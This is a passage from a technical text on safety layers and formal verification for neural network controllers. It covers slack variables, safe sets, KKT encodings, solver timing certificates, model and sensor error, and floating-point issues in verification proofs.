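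Designers often add a *slack variable* s, which measures how far the action exceeds its limit. If the safe set requires u ≤ b(x), the layer solves

minimise ½(u − û)² + λs subject to u ≤ b(x) + s, s ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

This problem always has a solution, because s can be as large as necessary. The penalty weight λ determines whether the layer uses slack when it doesn't have to. From position 5 with speed 2, where b(x) = 0 and the network proposes 0.8, λ = 0.5 gives u = 0.3, and the cart crashes even though a safe action was available. Any λ of at least 0.8 gives u = 0, the same answer as the hard constraint.

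Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty ensures that violations occur only where the problem with hard constraints has no solution. This is the exact penalty from the section on training, but its weight is easier to set here because we have a bound on how large it must be, which we lack for a penalty in the training loss. If the network's proposals also stay between −1 and 1, the slope of the first term never exceeds 2, so λ = 2 is enough in every state.

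At position 7 with speed 2.8, the safe set requires u ≤ −2.6. With λ = 2 the layer outputs full braking and a slack of s = 1.6. This is the best available action, but the cart still hits the wall. The layer now guarantees only that it satisfies the constraint whenever that is possible. If the designer has proved recursive feasibility and the plant behaves as the model predicts, the slack stays at zero and the guarantee is as strong as it would be without slack. Without such a proof, slack variables can hide infeasibility, because the layer returns an ordinary-looking action where it would otherwise have reported an error. It is therefore worth recording s and raising an alarm when it is positive.

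Some constraints, such as a limit on room temperature, allow recovery after a violation. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds soft constraints to a predictive safety filter so that the filter can bring the plant back within its limits after an unexpected disturbance or a bad starting state. This doesn't help when the violation can't be undone, such as when a cart hits a wall.

### Safe sets for larger plants

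A general procedure for computing the largest control-invariant set starts with all states that satisfy the constraint. It then removes every state from which no action leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. For the cart, the first round adds the condition p + v ≤ 10, the second adds p + 2v − 1 ≤ 10, and each further round adds the condition for the next n. Each round can be computed exactly because the plant is linear and the sets have flat sides.

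Nonlinear plants rarely have such convenient sets. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* does a similar computation on a grid of states and closely approximates the largest safe set. Once that is done, checking whether an action is safe takes little time. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the cart needs 10,000 grid points, and a quadrotor with twelve state variables needs 10²⁴.

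A barrier function takes less computation to obtain, but Schoellig and colleagues note that it generally covers only part of the safe set and is hard to construct for nonlinear plants. Dai and colleagues start from a conservative hand-designed barrier function and train a network to estimate how much further the safe set extends. A model predictive controller keeps the plant safe while they collect data. They tested the method on a double integrator and a ball on a tilting beam, both far smaller systems than a walking robot. A barrier function learned from data also has to be proved valid before anyone can rely on it, which took days for Li and colleagues' planar quadrotor.

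Predictive safety filters avoid most of this advance work because their terminal set can be small and simple, but they need more computation at run time. For a linear plant with flat-sided constraints, finding each plan means solving a QP. For a nonlinear plant the problem is not convex, so a solver may fail to find a valid plan even when one exists. The solver also has to finish before the next action is due, and the planning optimiser for the impact wrench was far too slow for that.

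## What a layer leaves to be proved, and what both kinds of guarantee assume

When a layer keeps the cart in its safe set, proving that the cart does not hit the wall doesn't require verifying the network. The proof concerns only the constraint set and the solver.

Everything else depends on the network. If the network always proposes u = −1, the layer never corrects it, and the cart rolls backwards for ever. The layer can also stop a policy from reaching its goal. If a robot's network always steers straight for the goal and an obstacle is in the way, the layer may hold the robot in front of the obstacle indefinitely. To prove that a policy with a layer reaches its goal or converges, a verifier has to analyse the network, the optimisation problem and the plant together.

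The layer helps a little, because the cart can't leave its safe set and the verifier can therefore discard any part of a box that lies outside it. But the verifier also has to work out what the optimisation does to a whole set of states at once. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) explains that this is hard because there is often no formula for the solution, and covering every state would mean solving infinitely many optimisation problems. Its method trains an ordinary network to approximate the optimiser and analyses that network instead. Such an analysis covers the real policy only if it includes a bound on the approximation error.

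### The pieces of a projection

A projection onto linear limits does have a formula once we know which limits are active. Take the two motors again, with a battery limit u₁ + u₂ ≤ b and a minimum of 0.5 for the second motor:

- If neither limit is active, the output is the proposal û.
- If only the battery's limit is active, the layer subtracts half the excess, (û₁ + û₂ − b)/2, from each motor.
- If only the minimum is active, the output is (û₁, 0.5).
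- If both are active, the output is (b − 0.5, 0.5).

Each formula is affine in û and b. For the general case, let H contain the active rows of A, and h the matching entries of b. If the rows of H are linearly independent, then

u = û − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹(Hû − h).

If A is the same in every state, the matrices in this formula are constants, so u is affine in û and h. If b is also an affine function of the state and û comes from a ReLU network, the whole policy is piecewise affine, as it would be without the layer.

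The cart's safe-set layer meets these conditions. Its limits are

nu ≤ 10 − p − (n + 1)v + n(n − 1)/2,

where the coefficient of u doesn't depend on the state and the right-hand side is affine in p and v. The simpler envelope W ≤ 10 does not meet them, because its limit on u contains a square root. A matrix A that varies with the state also causes trouble. With the limit xu ≤ 1 and the proposal 5, the output is 1/x for every x above 0.2, which is a curve. Barrier conditions for nonlinear plants often have such coefficients.

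The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of limits, because q limits have 2^q combinations of active ones, though many never occur. A box around m actions gives 3^m pieces, or 59,049 for ten actions, because each proposed action is below, within or above its range. The number of on/off patterns of ReLU neurons also grows exponentially, and verifiers can handle both in the same way.

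### Encoding the optimiser

Mixed-integer programming handles a ReLU neuron with a switch that is 0 or 1. The KKT conditions allow the same for an optimisation layer, with one switch per limit. The only condition that isn't linear is λᵢ(Aᵢu − bᵢ) = 0. With a switch βᵢ and a large enough number M, it becomes

0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ Mβᵢ and 0 ≤ bᵢ − Aᵢu ≤ M(1 − βᵢ).

The multiplier is zero if βᵢ = 0, and the action lies exactly on the limit if βᵢ = 1. For a single action with the limit u ≤ b, these conditions give u = û − max(0, û − b), which a single ReLU neuron can compute. A layer with 20 limits therefore adds as many switches as 20 extra neurons, which makes the verifier's problem larger for properties that the constraints don't settle.

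The encoding is valid only if the layer has a solution in every state under consideration, so feasibility has to be proved first. A state with no allowed action has no solution in the encoding either, and the check omits it without warning. The solver could then report a property as proved even though the policy has no output in some of the states under consideration.

The same conditions can be used to verify a layer whose constraints come from data. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety filter that learns the numbers in its QP. After training, a second optimisation problem searches for the worst case over all starting states in a safe set and all proposals û. If the worst case is safe, the filter is safe with any network in front of it. However, the search involves products of unknowns, which makes it nonconvex and much harder than an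 ordinary QP.

### A power converter

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), Schwan, Jones and Kuhn verified a policy that contains a QP. The policy controls a DC-DC converter, which turns one voltage into another by rapidly switching a current on and off. The state is a current and a voltage, and the action, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of time the switch is on.

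They trained a much smaller policy to imitate a model predictive controller (MPC), using 5,000 samples. The small policy has a linear layer, a QP with three non-negative variables, another linear layer and a clipping stage. With three limits, the QP's solution has at most eight pieces. They used a mixed-integer program to show that the two controllers' actions differ by at most 0.24, about a quarter of the whole range.

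To prove stability despite this difference, Schwan and colleagues used the cost of the MPC's best plan as a Lyapunov function and checked that it falls at every step. This proved convergence, but only from some region around the target, and the part of this region that they could compute was very small compared with what they expected the policy to handle.

Schwan and colleagues also used a different argument, which gives a more useful region. *Tube MPC* is a cautious form of MPC that tightens its limits to leave room for disturbances. Their tube controller could tolerate any disturbance of up to 0.1 in the action. They trained a plain network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it, and proved that the two actions never differ by more than 0.073. The tube controller can tolerate a disturbance of that size, so the loop with the network satisfies the constraints and converges to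 a small set around the target from every state in which the tube controller has a solution.

In a third test, the controlled system was the cart itself, with position and speed limited to ±10. Schwan and colleagues proved asymptotic stability even for some very small networks. An earlier method, based on the size and slope of the imitation error, would have required an error of at most 0.001, which none of the networks achieved.

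These proofs take a lot of computation. Schwan and colleagues ran Gurobi on 32 processor threads and plotted the solve times on a scale from one second to 10,000 seconds, almost three hours. The times grew exponentially with the number of layers and of neurons per layer. They also rose with the length of the MPC's plan, because a plan of 5 steps has 23 inequalities and a plan of 20 steps has 68, each with its own switch. The method still compares well with statistical testing. For a problem of similar size, Schwan and colleagues cite simulations that took about 500 hours to establish stability with a probability of 99%.

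### Solving a problem at every step

The converter needs a new action every 100 microseconds, and the small policy took between 22.0 and 27.5 microseconds to compute one on a cheap microcontroller. Engineers can compute the few pieces of such a small QP's solution in advance, so the microcontroller doesn't have to run a solver.

Larger problems have too many pieces for this, so a solver has to run at every step, and its slowest run matters more than its average. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, in *Learning Constrained Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees*, timed MPC on a linear model of a quadcopter with 12 state variables. On a laptop, the solver OSQP took 8.7 milliseconds on average and 95.7 milliseconds at worst. If the quadcopter needed a command every 20 milliseconds, the average run would finish in time, but the slowest would be about 76 milliseconds late.

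Real-time control therefore needs a proof that the solver always finishes within the sampling time, which *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with $O(n^3)$ Time Complexity* (2025) calls an execution time certificate. Such a proof usually bounds the number of iterations, and it also requires a processor whose time per iteration is predictable. Many fast solvers have no useful bound. In *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) note that most MPC solvers have to trade a guaranteed worst-case time against a good average time. Their own solver handles QPs in which the only constraints are lower and upper limits on each variable. Its iteration count is known in advance and grows with the square root of the number of variables. The solver is five times as fast as their previous certified one.

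A certified solver should also recognise quickly when no allowed action exists, so that a backup controller can take over. *EIQP* (2025) presents a solver that does this and has a certified execution time. *Active-set* methods, a common kind of solver, guess which limits are active and correct the guess step by step. Certifying their worst case requires a lot of computation before deployment.

A designer can reduce the solver's work by using a shorter plan or a simpler safe set, but the layer then rules out some safe actions. The layer also needs a model of the plant, written as explicit equations that the solver can use while the machine is running, whereas a verified network needs the model only for the proof.

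### Optimising before deployment

*Differentiable predictive control* (DPC), which Wu and Drgoňa used, does all its optimisation during training. Training simulates the closed loop from a sample of starting states and differentiates through the plant model to reduce the cost that an MPC would minimise, plus penalties for broken constraints.

A DPC policy is trained without the MPC solutions that an imitation policy learns from. On a system of two connected water tanks, Drgoňa and colleagues trained a DPC policy on 5,000 samples in 631 seconds. Training a policy to imitate the MPC took 1,928 seconds, including 130 seconds to generate the MPC's solutions.

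The finished policy is a plain network with no solver. The table gives its time per decision in milliseconds, with the slowest decision in brackets.

| Task | DPC network | Solver at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.20 (1.0) | 8.7 (95.7) |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 3.5 (7.0) | 135 (214) |
| Scaling test, 8-step plan | 1.9 (10.2) | 8.5 (92) |

Drgoňa and colleagues also ran the scaling test on *explicit MPC*, which computes every piece of the exact solution in advance and looks up the right one at run time. It was the fastest method for a one-step plan, at 0.15 milliseconds, but for an eight-step plan it needed 9.8 seconds per decision and 459 megabytes of memory, compared with 22 kilobytes for the network.

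The network's slowest decisions still took several times as long as its average ones. A network of this kind performs the same operations for every state, so the variation probably comes from other programs running on the laptop, and decision times should vary less on a dedicated processor.

DPC gains this speed by replacing hard constraints with penalties, which have the usual weaknesses. Drgoňa and colleagues offer a probabilistic guarantee instead. They simulated 7,000 runs on the tank system and counted a run as successful if it broke no constraint and ended in a target set. Hoeffding's inequality then gave a lower bound of about 97.9% on the true success rate for most of their policies, with about 98% confidence.

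Almost all the runs must have succeeded, because the bound could not have exceeded about 98% even if every run had. Showing a success rate of 99.99% with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 240 million runs without a failure. The inequality is loose at such high rates, and a bound designed for the case of no failures would need only about 41,000 runs.

Either bound holds only if the test states are independent of the training. As written, the paper's validation procedure tests the policy on the same starting states used to train it, which would invalidate the bound. The experiment had more test runs than training samples, so at least some of the test states must have been new.

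A DPC policy is an ordinary neural network, so engineers can supplement the statistics by trying to verify it with the methods from the earlier sections, or by adding an optimisation layer for the few constraints that must never fail.

### When the model is wrong

A closed-loop proof and a safety layer both use a model f of the plant. If f is wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the real plant.

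Suppose the cart's brakes are only 90% as strong as in the model. At position 5 with speed 2, the safe-set layer lets the cart coast, because in the model, full braking from position 7 stops it exactly at 10. The real cart goes from 7 to 9, where its speed is 1.1 instead of 1. Its next step takes it to 10.1, so it hits the wall even though every action satisfied the layer's constraints.

The remedy is to bound the error and design for the worst case. If the brakes always deliver between 90% and 100%, the designer can define the safe set by braking at 0.9 instead of 1. From position 5 with speed 2, the layer requires a braking command of at least 0.11. The cart stays off the wall for any brake strength in this range, but it brakes earlier than it needs to when the brakes are good. A verifier can cover the same range by treating the brake strength as an unknown input.

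Someone has to establish the bound by measurement, and neither a verifier nor a layer can check it. For the power converter, Schwan and colleagues used a linearised model, so their stability proof concerns that model. They also started up a real converter under the small policy, and its current and voltage stayed within their limits, which is encouraging but is a test of only one run. Statistical guarantees based on simulated runs also apply only to the model, so the 97.9% for the tanks refers to tanks that follow the equations exactly.

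When the plant changes, a layer's guarantee is easier to restore than a verified network's. If the brakes wear down to 80%, the designer can recompute the cart's safe set and replace a few numbers in the layer, whereas a verified network needs a new proof.

### When the state is uncertain

Most of these guarantees also assume that the policy receives the true state. Suppose the cart's position sensor can be off by 0.1 in either direction. A reading of 5 means the cart may be at 5.1, so at speed 2 the layer must require slight braking, u ≤ −0.05.

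This isn't quite enough to restore recursive feasibility. If the cart really was at 5.1, it is now at 7.1 with speed 1.95 and can only just stop in time. But the sensor may read 7.2, so the layer has to allow for a true position of 7.3, from which the cart couldn't stop in time. The layer's problem then has no solution, although the cart is safe. To avoid this, the layer can keep track of where the cart could have been one step earlier. It was at 5.1 at most and moved forward by 2, so it can't be beyond 7.1. Or the designer can make full braking the fallback.

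Cameras make this problem much worse, because a vision system has to infer position and speed from images. Its errors depend on lighting, dirt and whatever else is in view, and nobody has a reliable bound on them for every image a camera might produce. A layer that receives the wrong position will enforce the wrong limits, even if it works exactly as designed.

Verifiers can include the camera only by modelling it. The competition's proofs about the taxiing aircraft, for example, cover only images from the network that replaced the camera. Real images of the same runway may contain shadows or other aircraft that this network never produces. The racing drone's simulated crash rates were unreliable for a similar reason.

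### Proofs about real numbers

The proofs so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

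Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They found inputs for which a verifier had reported an image classifier as robust, but the running classifier changed its answer within the range the proof covered. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound the outputs of the real-number network and still fail to bound those of the deployed one. None of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks in general.

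Both results involve someone who searches for weak points or designs the network to have them. In networks from ordinary training, rounding errors are usually tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier that assumes real arithmetic on three such image classifiers. A search over ordinary test images found no false proofs at the standard perturbation sizes. Specially constructed images did produce false proofs, but only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. The proofs held in practice because the rounding errors happened to be small, which the verifier does not check.

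Murray then closed the gap for this kind of classifier by computing the usual bound on the real-number network and adding a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs. The method certifies somewhat fewer images, but the loss was small on every model except one, and each check takes milliseconds. Other solutions restrict the deployed system. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that compute with whole numbers, which avoids floating-point rounding. Szász and colleagues expect a practical verifier to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier reproduces exactly.

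For a control policy, a bound on the rounding error is enough to repair many proofs. An action that is off by at most a millionth equals the exact action plus a tiny disturbance, so a proof that tolerates disturbances that small covers it. Rounding errors can more easily invalidate proofs with almost no margin, such as proofs of Lyapunov conditions close to the resting point.

The verifier's own arithmetic also matters, because mixed-integer solvers normally work in floating point too. Schwan and colleagues warn that setting M too large makes their encoding numerically unstable.

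The organisers of the network verification competition had to deal with rounding when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample even if it fell short of violating the specification by a small tolerance, which meant they were checking a slightly different property. For example, the output u of the cart's network never exceeds 1, so the property u ≤ 1 is true. But u equals 1 for some inputs, and with a tolerance such an input could pass as a counterexample. The judges could then have accepted both "holds" and "fails" as correct.

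Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the judges run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample stands, and any tool that answered "holds" loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that answered "holds" are no longer penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one machine and not on another.

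### Solvers that stop early

Optimisation layers introduce a larger numerical error than rounding does, because most solvers approach the solution step by step and stop when the remaining error is below a tolerance or when they run out of time. The KKT encoding and the proof of recursive feasibility both assume the exact solution.

At position 7 with speed 2, the cart needs full braking. If the solver's tolerance lets it stop at u = −0.999 instead of −1, the cart reaches position 9 with speed 1.001. This is outside its safe set by a thousandth, so the layer's problem no longer has a solution and the solver fails. On the next step the cart reaches position 10.001, just past the wall.

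Braking at −0.999 is the same as having slightly weak brakes, so the same remedy works. The designer can compute the safe set for a brake strength of 0.999 and keep the tolerance below 0.001. But the solver must be certain to reach that tolerance in the time available, which again requires a certified iteration count.

Another option is a solver whose intermediate results are all allowed. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) presents such a layer for allowed actions that form an ellipsoid. It starts from an action known to be allowed and moves towards the network's proposal in a fixed number of steps, none of which leaves the ellipsoid. With fewer steps, the action may be further from the proposal than necessary, but it still satisfies the constraint. Solvers that approach the allowed set from outside, as HardNet++ does, may return an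 action that breaks the constraint if they stop early.
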